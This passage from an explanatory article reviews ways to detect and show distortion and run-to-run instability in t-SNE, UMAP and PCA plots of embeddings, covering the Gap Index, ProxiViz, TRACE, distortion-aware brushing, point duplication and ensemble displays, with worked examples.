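where 0 means that every share matches. Large gaps count for more than small ones, whether they are large in the plot or in the original space.

### Gaps in a flat sheet

The clearest case for measuring gaps is a dataset that needs no real reduction. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, scattered 3,000 points at random over an almost flat square. PCA reproduced the square, but t-SNE broke it up into clusters with gaps between them. They compared the plots using an earlier version of their measure, the Warping Index:

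| | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Stress (lower is better) | 0.0000 | 0.0196 |
| Trustworthiness (higher is better) | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Warping Index (lower is better) | 0.0010 | 0.7758 |

The Warping Index divides areas by the area of the largest triangle instead of the total area, so its values aren't directly comparable with those of the Gap Index. But the Gap Index also heavily penalises the t-SNE plot of the flat sheet from the previous section. The Gap Index's map of that plot shows the gaps in red and the clusters in blue, so an analyst can see that both are artefacts.

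Stress and trustworthiness probably miss the gaps because the gaps are narrow compared with the whole sheet. Points on either side of a gap moved only slightly and remained near neighbours, but the triangles between them were tiny to begin with, so a small movement could multiply their area. The high trustworthiness is still correct, and the t-SNE plot would work well for finding a point's neighbours, but it would mislead someone counting clusters.

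### What red and blue mean in practice

The 2026 paper also applies the Gap Index to a plot of neural network embeddings. The researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and used t-SNE to plot its 64-number embeddings of 10,000 images. The plot showed ten compact clusters, one per digit, with red gaps between them. The gap between 5 and 8 was a stronger red than the one between 4 and 8, which suggests that t-SNE had exaggerated it more.

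The colours inside the clusters also showed how varied the embeddings were. The cluster for 1 was mostly red, so its embeddings were more alike than they looked in the plot, while the cluster for 5 was bluer than the others, so its embeddings were more varied. For "cell", the same display could help an analyst judge whether the phone uses are really as varied as the prison uses.

A region can turn red even when the projection has not increased any distances within it. In one test, points covered five faces of a cube, and PCA projected them straight through the open side. The face opposite the opening kept its exact size but turned red, because the other four collapsed into lines and left it filling almost the whole plot instead of a fifth of the total area. Using raw areas instead of shares avoids this for PCA, but doesn't work for t-SNE, whose plots have no meaningful scale.

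High-dimensional embeddings pose a more serious problem. If all the original distances are similar, all the original triangles have similar areas. Large triangles in the plot then turn red and small ones turn blue, so the colours mostly repeat what the density of the dots already shows. Red can still be a correct warning, as it would be for the almost equidistant clusters described in the first section, where t-SNE exaggerated the gap. The researchers suggest trying a different distance measure when the original distances are this similar.

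The index can also miss errors. Stretching a whole plot in one direction changes its shape but not each triangle's share of the total area. Strongly compressed areas are hard to see because they are small, and the optional blurring that hides the triangles' edges can erase these areas completely.

### The costs of using colour

Analysts often use colour for class labels, and a coloured dot cannot easily show both a digit's class and its stress. Colouring the background to show stress leaves the dots free, but ten class colours would be hard to read on top of red and blue regions. The Gap Index paper shows the digits twice, once with class colours and once with the distortion, so the reader has to compare two pictures. Colange and colleagues instead use small images of the digits as markers, which identify each point without colour. An analyst of the word "cell" could similarly mark each sense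 with a letter.

The colour scale also affects how severe an error looks. Colange and colleagues gave the strongest colour to every error above a chosen limit, and note that lowering this limit makes the same distortion look worse. Two analysts who use different limits, blurring or values of $k$ could therefore disagree about which regions to distrust, so a team should agree on these settings before comparing conclusions.

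There is little evidence on how well people read such displays. In a pilot experiment by Heulot and colleagues, participants counted clusters more accurately with a smoothed background than with coloured dots or Voronoi cells, and preferred it overall. But the colours showed original distances from a selected point, not errors, so the result may not apply to error maps. The papers on bundled lines, neighbour lines and the Gap Index rely on examples that the researchers interpreted themselves.

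Marking an unreliable region also doesn't show the analyst the correct picture. Martins and colleagues recommend first asking whether the marked points matter for the question at hand. If they do, the analyst can try another method or other settings, but the new plot may only move the errors elsewhere, and the displays don't show which setting to change. In the six-point example, a black Voronoi cell indicates that the analyst shouldn't assume C is a phone use, but only C's original distances to the other points show that it is a prison use.

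## Does showing each point's original neighbours correct misreadings?

An interactive plot can show information that the black cell around C does not. When the analyst points at a dot, the program marks the points that were close to it in the original space. This corrects some misreadings, especially about whether two groups belong together, but it takes time and helps much less with questions about the whole plot.

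### Recolouring the plot around one point

ProxiViz, which Aupetit traces to his 2007 paper on colouring Voronoi cells, colours the whole plot to show each point's original distance from one reference point. The analyst selects the reference point by moving the cursor over a dot. The colours change whenever the cursor reaches another dot, but the dots stay where they are.

In the six-point example, pointing at the misplaced C would give these distances:

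| | A | B | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from C in the plot | 29 | 27 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Original distance from C | 5 | 3 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

If dark means close, A and B turn dark at the far end of the plot, while E and F stay pale right beside C. The analyst can see that C is among the wrong points and where it belongs. Pointing at E also reveals the error. D and F turn dark because they are only 2 and 3 units away, but C stays pale at 17. CheckViz left E white, but ProxiViz can't miss C in the same way because it has no cut-off such as $k$.

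The colours depend on the distance measure. If a language model's embeddings all point in similar directions, most of the plot takes on nearly the same colour. Stretching the colour scale would bring out the differences, but it would also make trivial differences look important.

Reading the colours also takes effort. Aupetit points out that people group nearby dots automatically. This makes patterns easy to find when colour and position agree, but when they disagree, the reader has to work out which is wrong. In ProxiViz, colour shows the original distance, so the position is the one to doubt, but readers still see the groups that the positions suggest.

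### Testing ProxiViz against a plain plot

Heulot and colleagues tested whether these colours help analysts despite the effort. In their experiment, 24 analysts did four tasks involving outliers and clusters on projections of eight datasets, with a plain plot and with ProxiViz. The total of 1,536 trials is consistent with every analyst doing every task on every dataset with both displays ($24 \times 4 \times 8 \times 2$).

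| Judgement | Change in accuracy with ProxiViz |
|---|---|
| Outliers | 16% higher |
| Whether two groups belong together | 35% higher |
| The same, hard questions only | 74% higher |
| Number of clusters | No improvement |

These gains are probably percentage points, not relative increases. The lowest accuracy in the experiment was near 5%, and a relative gain of 74% would raise that to only about 9%.

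If accuracy on the hard questions rose by 74 points, it was at most 26% with the plain plot. Guessing whether two groups belong together would be right about half the time, so the plain plot led most of the analysts to the wrong answer rather than just leaving them unsure.

A display can make readings much more accurate and still increase disagreement among analysts. If only 10% of analysts answer a yes-or-no question correctly, two randomly chosen analysts disagree 18% of the time, by the formula $2p(1-p)$ given earlier. When they agree, they are nearly always both wrong. If accuracy rises by 74 points to 84%, disagreement rises to 27%. Heulot and colleagues did not report agreement, so this is only an illustration.

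The improvement for outliers makes sense because an isolated dot may be a point that is really unlike the others, or one that the projection failed to place near the points it resembles. *embComp* (2019), a tool for comparing sets of vectors, describes documents that shared only 7 of their 50 nearest neighbours between the two versions compared. One explanation it suggests is that documents end up as outliers in two dimensions when they cannot be placed near their original neighbours. With ProxiViz, an analyst who points at such a document would see dark dots elsewhere in the plot, whereas every dot would be pale around a real outlier.

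Analysts took two to three times as long to answer with ProxiViz. The extra time is reasonable for one important question but a lot for routine browsing. Analysts made more mistakes with the plain plot than with ProxiViz, yet were about equally confident. They may therefore not notice when they need help, so they could leave an on-request tool unused on the questions where it matters most.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

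Every analyst used the plain plot first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. By the time they used ProxiViz, they had already done all the tasks once and had probably seen the same datasets. The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with each display, but ProxiViz reveals the original distances, and people who used it first could have remembered them when they moved on to the plain plot.

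Practice probably doesn't explain the 74-point gain, especially on questions where the plain plot was misleading, because seeing the plot again wouldn't make it less misleading. Practice is a more plausible explanation for the 16-point gain for outliers. Practice should also have improved counting, which did not improve, although it could help with some tasks more than others.

Participants used ProxiViz second, and people usually get faster with practice, so the order probably doesn't explain why they answered more slowly with it. Tiredness could explain part of the delay, but it is unlikely to have doubled or tripled their answer times.

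The datasets were small and had known clusters, which researchers need to mark answers right or wrong. Every question therefore had a definite answer, but questions about embeddings of "cell" may not have one where the prison and biology senses blend into each other. An analyst can also point at a fair share of the dots in a small dataset within a minute or two, but not with 7,500 uses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing original distances corrects specific errors in small plots, but much weaker evidence about large plots of unlabelled embeddings.

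### Drawing lines to neighbours and highlighting groups

A program can highlight only a dot's nearest neighbours instead of recolouring every dot. *Emblaze* (2022), a tool for comparing embedding spaces, draws lines from a dot to its nearest neighbours in the original space when the analyst points at it or selects it. Long lines reveal missing neighbours, and a nearby dot without a line may be a false neighbour.

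Lines are easier to follow than colours, but they don't show how far away the neighbours are. A point in the middle of a dense cluster and a remote outlier can both have ten lines. Emblaze therefore also lets the analyst select all points within a chosen distance of a central point, measured in the original space. For a true outlier, this selection can be empty.

Analysts often want the neighbours of a whole group. For a group $S$, Emblaze gives each candidate neighbour $y$ a score that adds up the inverse of its rank for every selected point that has it as a neighbour:

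$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{x} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_x(y)}$$

It then lists the ten candidates with the highest scores. Suppose that an analyst selects C, D, E and F in the six-point plot because they look like one group. With two neighbours per point, the scores are:

| | E | D | B | F | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Selected points with this neighbour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

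B and F have the same score, although F is the second neighbour of both D and E, while B is the first neighbour of C alone. Emblaze shows the count as a bar beside each neighbour, because a plain list could suggest that B resembles the whole group. Low bars can mean the group is a mixture.

*Pattern or Artifact?* (Heiter, Martens and colleagues, 2024) presents TRACE, a browser-based tool that highlights every point that is an original neighbour of at least one selected point. If an analyst selected C, D, E and F, TRACE would highlight all five points in the table. The analyst would see that the apparent phone group has neighbours across the gap, but would have to select smaller groups to find out that only C has them.

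TRACE also helps analysts decide where to look. They can first colour each point by the share of its original neighbours it has kept, or by how well the plot preserves the order of its distances to other points. A small cluster with low scores is worth checking more closely. The analyst can then draw a loop around it to highlight its original neighbours, or select one of its points and recolour the plot by original distance from that point, much as in ProxiViz.

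Such lookups are slow on large datasets, so TRACE computes the scores in advance and uses approximate nearest neighbours. Computing all the scores for five projections took about as long as running t-SNE once. Heiter and colleagues did not test whether people read plots more accurately with TRACE, so the ProxiViz experiment supports it only indirectly.

### Moving the dots while the analyst selects a cluster

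Colours and lines leave false neighbours in place, so an analyst who selects a cluster by drawing around it will include false neighbours and leave out missing ones. *ProxiLens* (Heulot, Aupetit and Fekete, 2013) introduced a lens that the analyst moves across the plot. It pushes the false neighbours of one selected point to the edge of a circle and uses colour to mark missing neighbours outside it.

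Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2022), in *Distortion-aware Brushing for Reliable Cluster Analysis in Multidimensional Projections*, extended this idea from one point to a growing selection. ("Brushing" means selecting dots by dragging over them.) The analyst works with a circular brush:

1. **Find a place to start.** The program draws dots more opaquely if they lie in a dense region of the original space. Where possible, it draws each dot as a small picture of the item.
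2. **Check the surroundings.** As the brush passes over the plot, the program finds the covered point with the densest original surroundings, together with its close neighbours under the brush. These are the seed points. All other dots become darker the closer they are to the seed points in the original space.
3. **Pause.** After 0.8 seconds, the program moves the dots. It pulls points that clearly belong with the seed points into a central area, pushes points that clearly don't belong out of the way, and places uncertain ones in a ring between the two. Moving the brush again sends them all back.
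4. **Drag.** Pressing the mouse button selects the covered dots. The program recalculates which points are close to the selection and moves the dots again, and this repeats until the analyst releases the button.

The program does not use plain distances to decide what is close. It first measures the similarity of two points by the neighbours they share. If a shared neighbour is the $m$th nearest to one point and the $n$th nearest to the other, it adds

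$$(k+1-m)(k+1-n)$$

to their similarity. For $k=3$, suppose that P's neighbours are X, Y and Z in that order, and Q's are Y, W and X. X adds $3 \times 1 = 3$ and Y adds $2 \times 3 = 6$, so the similarity is 9. Because this depends only on the order of the neighbours, it can still distinguish points when their distances are almost equal.

A point's closeness to the selection is its total similarity to its selected neighbours divided by its total similarity to all its neighbours. If a use of "cell" to mean a phone has four neighbours with similarities 9, 6, 3 and 2, and the analyst has selected the first two, its closeness is $15/20 = 0.75$. The program places it in the ring, nearer the inside than the outside. It would place a point with a closeness of 1 in the central area and a point with a closeness of 0 outside the ring.

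The analyst decides how much of the ring to include and can erase points afterwards, which matters when the original distances don't match the categories the analyst has in mind. In a demonstration by Jeon with 480 pictures of clothing, T-shirts and dresses overlapped in the original space. The brushed cluster contained some of the wrong garments, and the user had to recognise them in the pictures and remove them by hand.

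### Two studies of distortion-aware brushing

Jeon's dissertation reports two studies with 12 people each. Participants saw pictures of handwritten digits and had to select every example of one digit. The plots contained two to four digits, with 100 to 200 pictures of each. Before making the plots, the researchers reduced the data to ten dimensions with PCA and chose digits that formed well-separated clusters in the original space.

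Participants compared the new technique with three older ones that also use the original data. One draws a box around the chosen points in the original space, another draws a ball around them, and the third adds the original neighbours of every point the user paints over. The order of the techniques varied between participants, which avoided the main weakness of the ProxiViz experiment.

In the first study, the researchers varied the distortion in the plots. Carefully tuned t-SNE produced little distortion, t-SNE with a perplexity of 1 produced many missing neighbours, and random two-dimensional projections produced many false neighbours. Each participant completed 36 of the 432 trials. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect selection.

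In plots with little distortion, all four techniques averaged above 0.85, with no significant differences. In plots with many missing or many false neighbours, distortion-aware brushing was significantly more accurate than each of the others. As distortion increased, its accuracy stayed about the same while theirs fell. It was also significantly slower. An analyst who knows a plot has little distortion can therefore save time with an older technique, although a high quality score alone does not guarantee low distortion (see the section on quality metrics).

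The second study, with 12 new participants, varied how irregular the clusters were. Distortion-aware brushing was again the most accurate and the slowest. Cluster shape had an overall effect on accuracy, but follow-up comparisons found no reliable differences. Jeon suggests the digits may not have differed enough in shape.

The studies also tested whether showing original closeness helps on its own. Participants had no opacity cues from steps 1 and 2 in a third of the trials, only the density cue in another third, and both the density and closeness cues in the rest. The cues had no significant effect on accuracy in either study. Jeon argues that they became more useful as distortion increased, citing smaller F-values for completion times. But smaller F-values mean weaker evidence of an effect, and none of these results was significant. The interviews provide better support, as 7 of the 24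 participants said the closeness cue helped them decide quickly what to do next.

This seems to conflict with the ProxiViz results, but the tasks were different. Participants who can see a picture of a 3 among the 8s don't need a change in opacity to know that it is in the wrong place. The pictures also limit how far the results apply to text. For "cell", an analyst would have to read a sentence to get the same information, which takes much longer than recognising a digit. The researchers also didn't compare their technique with an ordinary loop drawn around the dots, the method most analysts would otherwise use.

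In the interviews, 20 of the 24 participants said they felt most confident with distortion-aware brushing. Eight said the visible cluster reassured them they were doing well. In these studies, their confidence was mostly justified. But the technique gathers similar points around any starting point, so a neat cluster can also form around part of a continuous cloud. Jeon warns that moving the points may reinforce confirmation bias, because people tend to select points that resemble those they already have. He recommends the technique for exploration and advises against publishing what it reveals without further checks.

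### Drawing one point in two places

Some points have no correct position in any plot because they resemble two groups that don't resemble each other. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *When One Point Is Not Enough*, use the word "jaguar" as an example, since it belongs near both big cats and car makers. An ordinary projection places it with one group or with neither. Their method draws a copy in each:

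1. Link neighbouring points in a graph, as UMAP does.
2. Thin out the graph by removing links that contribute little to its overall connections.
3. For each point, take the part of the graph within $r$ links of it (they use $r=2$) and remove the point. If what remains falls into more pieces than before, the point was holding separate neighbourhoods together.
4. Replace the point with one copy per piece, and give each copy the links to that piece.
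5. Draw the new graph. Crosses mark the copies, and dashed lines join them when the analyst selects one.

The method doesn't create copies for pieces that consist of one point or have much weaker links than the strongest piece. For instance, if a point's links to three pieces have total weights of 2, 1.5 and 0.05, a 5% threshold removes the third, which has 2.5% of the weight of the first. The point then appears twice.

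The researchers applied this to a network that reads house numbers from photographs. They plotted its 512-number embeddings of 5,000 images and examined a 1 that the network had misclassified as a 7. The new plot showed one copy of this image among the 7s and another among the 1s, so its embedding had retained some similarity to the correct digit. UMAP had placed the image only among the 7s, which could suggest that the network had misclassified it without any uncertainty.

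Showing a point in a second location can also expose a poor distance measure. In a plot of handwritten digits, the method placed one 8 among both the 8s and the 1s. Few people would think the image looked like a 1, but the distances were based on pixel differences, which put the 8 close to three 1s. An analyst who concluded that the digit was hard to read would have misinterpreted the plot.

The method finds only isolated cases. If two uses of "cell" both lie between the prison and biology senses, removing one still leaves the other connecting the two groups, so the program marks neither as ambiguous. A boundary with many intermediate uses would therefore show no crosses, even though it might be the most ambiguous part of the data. The number of copies also depends on the settings. When the researchers linked each house number to more neighbours, the graph became better connected and the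 method generally split fewer points.

Trustworthiness and continuity can't replace this analysis. Among the handwritten digits, the ambiguous points had scores across the whole range, because these metrics don't distinguish a point that belongs in two neighbourhoods from one that the algorithm has misplaced. Pointing at an ambiguous dot in ProxiViz could reveal both of its neighbourhoods, but only if the analyst happened to choose that dot, whereas copies are visible from the start. But a reader who counts dots will count some items twice, and no user study has tested whether people understand the copies correctly.

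### Why local corrections don't add up to an overview

The program can always draw the distances from one point correctly by placing every other point at the right distance from it, but the distances between those other points may then be wrong. For example, the four points from the first section are all 1 apart. If the program puts one in the centre and spaces the other three evenly around it at distance 1, the distances from the centre are correct, but the outer points are 1.73 apart instead of 1. Choosing a different centre corrects that point's distances and distorts others.

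Distortion-aware brushing has the same limitation. It corrects the area around the selection but can add new errors elsewhere, and the analyst can no longer see how the cluster fits into the original plot. The program can return all the dots to their original positions while keeping the colours of the selected clusters, which restores this context but also the original distortions.

ProxiViz leaves every point in place, but it shows the distances from only one point at a time. With 7,500 uses of "cell", there are 7,500 colourings and about 28 million pairs of points. To count clusters, the analyst has to remember which points were dark in one view, compare them with the next, and decide whether overlapping dark areas form one group or two. Checking a few well-chosen points can be enough to judge whether two given groups belong together. This difference probably explains why ProxiViz helped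 people with that task but not with counting groups.

Analysts who check only a few dots can also miss the errors. If 75 of the 7,500 uses are badly misplaced and an analyst points at 20 dots chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the 75 is only about 18%. Most people would instead choose dots that look odd and pass over a misplaced one in the middle of a tidy cluster. Colouring the dots by their scores first, as TRACE allows, improves the chance of finding the errors.

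Two analysts exploring the same plot will usually inspect different points, so they base their conclusions on different evidence. A team could reduce this difference by agreeing in advance which points everyone will check, such as those with the lowest scores and a random sample of the rest.

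## How can an analyst see what would change in another run?

The aids described so far all start from a single projection. If an analyst ran UMAP again on the same 7,500 uses of "cell", some dots would land elsewhere, and a cluster that looked convincing might split or merge with another. The analyst can check which features persist by making an ensemble, a set of projections of the same data with different random seeds or slightly altered inputs, and comparing them.

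### Where the differences come from

*GhostUMAP2* (Jung, Fujiwara and Jo, 2025) traces the randomness in the standard UMAP software to three sources. The software adds a little random noise to the initial layout. When it pushes dots apart, it computes the push on each dot from a small random sample of the others (five by default) rather than all of them. It also runs calculations in parallel without coordinating them, so the result can depend on which finishes first.

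t-SNE can involve much less chance. In the implementation behind *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022), only the approximate search for nearest neighbours would have depended on the seed. The researchers computed the neighbours exactly, so t-SNE gave the same result every time.

PCA has no such randomness, but its axes can still be unstable. *Ten quick tips for effective dimensionality reduction* warns that if two components have almost the same variance, a slight change in one observation can produce completely different axes. If these are the first and second components, the change is harmless because the plot only rotates. If they are the second and third, the plot may show a different projection of the data.

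Settings such as perplexity can also change the plot, but the analyst chooses them. It makes sense to vary the seed, the settings and the data separately, because a change in the plot means something different in each case.

Fixing the random seed usually makes a plot reproducible, so everyone on a team sees the same picture. They will probably agree more as a result, but only because nobody has seen the plots that other seeds would produce.

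### Lining up two runs

Two runs can produce the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, so comparing their raw coordinates would be misleading. Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt (2026) point out in *Visualizing stability* that t-SNE's objective depends only on the distances between dots, and shifting or rotating the whole plot doesn't change them.

Procrustes alignment removes these differences. It holds one plot fixed and shifts, rotates and scales the other until corresponding dots are as close together as possible. (Many versions also allow a mirror image.) If $x_i$ is the position of dot $i$ in the fixed plot and $y_i$ its position in the other, the program looks for the shift $t$, rotation $R$ and scale $s$ that minimise

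$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - (s R y_i + t) \rVert^2$$

The remaining sum measures how much the plots differ. A common version of the Procrustes distance divides this sum by the total squared distance of the fixed dots from their centre, which gives a value between 0 (the same arrangement) and 1.

Suppose that one run places the six points from the earlier example correctly, and that another moves C beyond the phone uses:

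| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Second run | 0 | 2 | 29 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Second run after alignment | 2.6 | 3.8 | 19.9 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 17.5 |

The Procrustes distance is 0.57. Only C differs between the runs, but the alignment shrinks the second plot to about 60% of its size to bring C closer, which makes every point appear to have moved. After alignment, F's two positions are 7.5 units apart, although both runs put it in the same place. A few badly placed points can therefore make stable ones look unstable.

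Alignment also moves the whole plot as one piece. If two runs drew the same three clusters for "cell" but swapped the positions of two, the Procrustes distance could be large, although an analyst would count the same clusters and find the same uses in each. Conversely, according to *ibUMAP* (2026), a clustering algorithm run on the plots can return different groups even when the overall layouts stay similar. One of the paper's measures of stability avoids alignment by checking how many of each point's 15 nearest neighbours in one plot are also among its 15 nearest in the other.

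With more than two runs, the simplest approach is to align each one to a single reference plot, but the result depends partly on which plot the analyst picks. *Resampling and averaging coordinates on data* (2024) instead uses generalised Procrustes alignment, which fits all the plots to one another.

### Up to 1,000 runs on 31 datasets

How much UMAP varies between runs depends heavily on the data. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with default settings on 31 datasets, including images, measurements of single cells and 5,013 word vectors from a language model. They made 1,000 projections of most datasets and fewer of the largest, down to 10. For each dataset, they measured the Procrustes distance from the first projection to each of the others.

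Both the average distance and its spread differed greatly between datasets. For one set of 200 points arranged in circles, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run. Two analysts using identical settings on these data could count different numbers of clusters. This disagreement would add to cluster ambiguity, in which people divide the same plot into clusters differently.

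If every run is measured against the first, an unusual first run would make the dataset look less stable than it is. Averaging the distance between all pairs of runs would avoid this but require more computation.

### When every run shows the same false pattern

More worryingly, a plot can be stable across runs and still be misleading. Nylund and colleagues applied UMAP to points from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which has no clusters. The plots showed patches of higher and lower density that the distribution does not have. These patches barely changed between runs, and the median of 1,000 aligned plots looked almost identical to a single plot.

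Rerunning UMAP could not expose this error because every run used the same points. Any random sample contains some patches that are slightly denser by chance. UMAP links neighbouring points into essentially the same graph each time, so it finds the same patches and exaggerates them. Changing the seed only shows how much the picture depends on UMAP's random choices. Even a careful analyst who ran UMAP ten times could take the agreement as proof that the patches were real.

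To test for this, the analyst has to change the data. The researchers tried two ways of doing so before each run:

- **Adding noise.** Every vector changes slightly at random, so small accidental patches fall in different places each time and tend to fade in the median. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false structure with little average effect on quality metrics.
- **Subsampling.** Each run uses only part of the data, and the median for a point comes from the runs that include it. With 1,000 runs on 10% of the data each, every point appears in at least 100. Subsampling is also faster and suits data that noise would spoil, such as vectors of zeros and ones.

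With stronger changes, whether more noise or smaller samples, the median plots preserved neighbourhoods less well but improved on several measures of clusters and long distances. Distance consistency, for example, was best with 25% noise. For an analyst looking for the uses most like a given one, the less accurate neighbourhoods would outweigh these improvements.

Changing the data can also remove a real cluster. If only 20 of the 7,500 uses of "cell" had a rare sense, a 10% sample would contain about two of them, too few to form a visible cluster. So if a small cluster disappears, that is weak evidence that it was false.

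A pattern that appears in every altered copy may still not be real. The copies all come from the same dataset, so a patch that arose by chance will appear in all of them if it is large compared with the noise. Fresh data provide a stronger test. In Irizarry's example, UMAP's false groups changed with each new sample.

An analyst can also check what the plot looks like when the data has little structure. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a procedure that shuffles each measured feature separately across all the cells, then projects the shuffled data with the same method and settings as the original. Shuffling keeps the values of every feature but destroys the relations between features. If an analyst did this and saw similar clumps in both plots, the method alone would be enough to explain the clumps in the original.

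### Five displays of an ensemble

Nobody can compare 1,000 scatterplots by eye. Nylund and her co-authors therefore tried five ways of condensing them, each of which leaves something out:

| Display | What it draws | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Median plot | Each dot at its median position, with colour for its average movement | Where the dot moved to, and whether clusters split or merged |
| Small multiples | A few whole runs side by side, from most to least like a reference | The movement of single points, and how common each layout is |
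| Confidence ellipses | Two ellipses around each dot's average position | Separate alternative positions, and points that move together |
| Movement lines | Lines joining a dot's positions in successive runs | The usual position of a dot, and most individual dots |
| Density contours | Outlines around the areas where dots from all runs are densest | Which points are in each area, and how far each one moves |

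The researchers demonstrated all five on the recordings of human activities mentioned earlier. The median plot is the easiest to read because it looks like an ordinary scatterplot, but a reader who ignores the colours will mistake it for one. Small multiples show more clearly how clusters split or merge, but by design they include the most extreme result, which may occur only once in a thousand runs.

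The ellipses cover one and three standard deviations, or about 39% and 99% of a dot's positions if those positions form one bell-shaped cloud. In the example, two clusters on the left had small ellipses and looked stable, while a few dots between them had very large ones. But a dot might instead land in one of two places 10 units apart, half the time in each. Its ellipses would then centre on the midpoint, where it never lands, and the larger one would reach about 10 units past both places. A cluster that moves as a block would also get large ellipses, even if it always had the same members.

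Movement lines show the route between such alternative positions. The program counts the lines that cross each pixel and shows the counts on a logarithmic scale, so rare long movements stay visible next to crowded areas. In the activity data, tangled lines on the left belonged to outliers that jumped a long way in almost every run. The order of the runs is arbitrary but affects the picture. A dot that lands left, left, right, right produces one long line, while the same positions in the order left, right, left, right produce three.

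Density contours enclose the smallest areas that hold 50% and 95% of the estimated density. They help an analyst check whether a cluster keeps appearing in the same place. Drawn alone, they can suggest a cluster where there are very few dots. In the example, one small contour looked like a separate group, but the binned counts underneath showed that very few dots landed there. The researchers therefore recommend drawing the counts and contours together.

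These comparisons are the researchers' judgements. They did not test any of the displays with users, and they leave the question of which displays help with which tasks to future work. For example, an analyst might well read a large ellipse as a large cluster, and only an experiment would show how often that happens.

### Is the median a position from a real run?

The program builds the median plot by aligning the runs and taking the median of each dot's horizontal and vertical positions separately. Nylund and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because, they write, it guarantees that each dot's position occurs in at least one run. If a dot alternates between two places, the mean would fall between them, which the median supposedly avoids.

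The guarantee does not hold in two dimensions. Suppose three runs put a dot at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1). The median of 0, 1 and 2 is 1, and the median of 0, 5 and 1 is also 1, so the program draws the dot at (1, 1), where no run put it. Its two coordinates come from different runs.

The result also depends on the orientation of the plot. If the analyst rotates the three positions by 45 degrees, takes the median and rotates the result back, the dot lands at (1.5, 1.5). Orientation has no meaning in a UMAP plot, so it shouldn't affect where the dot lands.

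With an even number of runs, the claim can fail on a single axis, because the median is usually calculated as the average of the two middle values. If 500 runs put a dot at 0 and 500 put it at 10, the median is 5, the in-between position that the method was supposed to avoid. If the split is 501 to 499, the median is a position that some runs produced, but the plot doesn't show the other position, which is almost as common.

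Even if every position in a median plot came from a real run, the positions could come from different runs, so two dots might appear side by side that no run placed together. This may matter little in practice, since the researchers found few meaningful differences between the median, the mean and two other averages. But an analyst who wants a layout that UMAP produced should choose the run closest to all the others.

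### How faithfulness changes when the data change

Ensemble displays show how far dots move, but dots can move without the projection becoming less accurate. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) test whether a method stays faithful when the data change slightly. They alter a dataset in three ways: drawing a new sample from it in which points can repeat, duplicating unusual points, and adding noise. They increase the strength of each change in steps, with ten altered datasets per step and five seeds for t-SNE and UMAP. They then score every projection against its own altered data, using trustworthiness and other metrics, and plot how the scores change.

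Across five datasets, t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on trustworthiness and continuity. But its lead did not make it insensitive:

- When the samples of newsgroup posts got smaller, its scores fell more sharply than UMAP's.
- A little noise in data from developing worm cells lowered the scores of both methods. In the t-SNE plot, the paths that traced the cells' development became less distinct, and some collapsed towards the centre.
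- Duplicating unusual blood cells clearly lowered t-SNE's trustworthiness. With only 2% more points, one type of cell spread out and mixed with another.

In the last case, t-SNE's trustworthiness was still higher than UMAP's at every strength. Under the framework, t-SNE is therefore the better choice for finding neighbours in these data, but analysts should not rely on the boundary between those two cell types.

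Linear methods were also affected. In the worm data, duplicating 1% of the cells, chosen mainly from the unusual ones, left only one of several developmental paths clearly visible in the PCA plot. Duplicating unusual cells improved the MDS plot, though, perhaps because it gave the rare stages of development more weight.

A score can stay steady across runs while the plot changes, because the framework compares each projection only with the data behind it. When Hasan and colleagues applied both methods to the same resampled data, distances between dots varied much more from plot to plot with UMAP than with t-SNE, yet average trustworthiness was similar. An analyst needs to look at the plots as well as the scores to see whether the phone cluster would still appear in another run.

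The framework sets no limit for how much change is too much, because that depends on the task. It is also slow compared with making one plot. For 6,188 worm cells, testing four projection methods took about 43 minutes per type of change on a fast 16-core laptop.

### Stability scores for single points

An overall score can hide a few unstable points. Hasan and colleagues therefore also draw one projection of the unaltered data, in which a dot's colour shows its trustworthiness or continuity and its size shows how much that score varied across the altered versions. A large dot marks a point whose neighbourhood the method preserves in some versions but not in others.

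GhostUMAP2 finds points whose positions depend on chance, using a single run. It gives each point several "ghosts", copies with the same original vector that start at random places within a distance $r$ of the point's initial position. The ghosts move by the same rules as the point, but different random samples of other points push them away. If all the ghosts finish within a distance $d$ of the point, the point is $(r,d)$-stable.

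Jung and colleagues illustrate this with an ambiguous handwritten digit that could be a 0 or a 2. UMAP places it near the 0s, so a reader would conclude that it is clearly different from a 2. Two of its four ghosts end up near the 0s and the other two near the 2s, so its position depended largely on chance.

All the ghosts share one plot, so the analyst doesn't need Procrustes alignment. They don't affect the positions of the real dots, so they can show only how one point might move while the rest of the plot stays as it is. Every point in the phone cluster could be stable by this measure even if another run would split the cluster in two. Ghosts also use the original data, so they can't reveal that the patches in the Gaussian example are false.

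Zabel and her co-authors developed a score for each dot in a finished t-SNE plot by calculating how far the dot would move if each input value changed very slightly, then adding up these effects. If the analyst knows how uncertain the measurements are, the program can also animate the plot so that the dots move through other plausible positions.

They tried this on gene activity in a bacterium at eight time points, with three measurements at each. t-SNE separated the early times from the late ones. Most dots hardly moved in the animation, but the sixth time point drifted between the groups on either side of it, which made sense because the bacterium was changing its metabolism then. The calculation assumes that small changes in the data have proportionally small effects, so it would miss cases where slightly different data produce a completely different t-SNE layout.

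### Evidence from text

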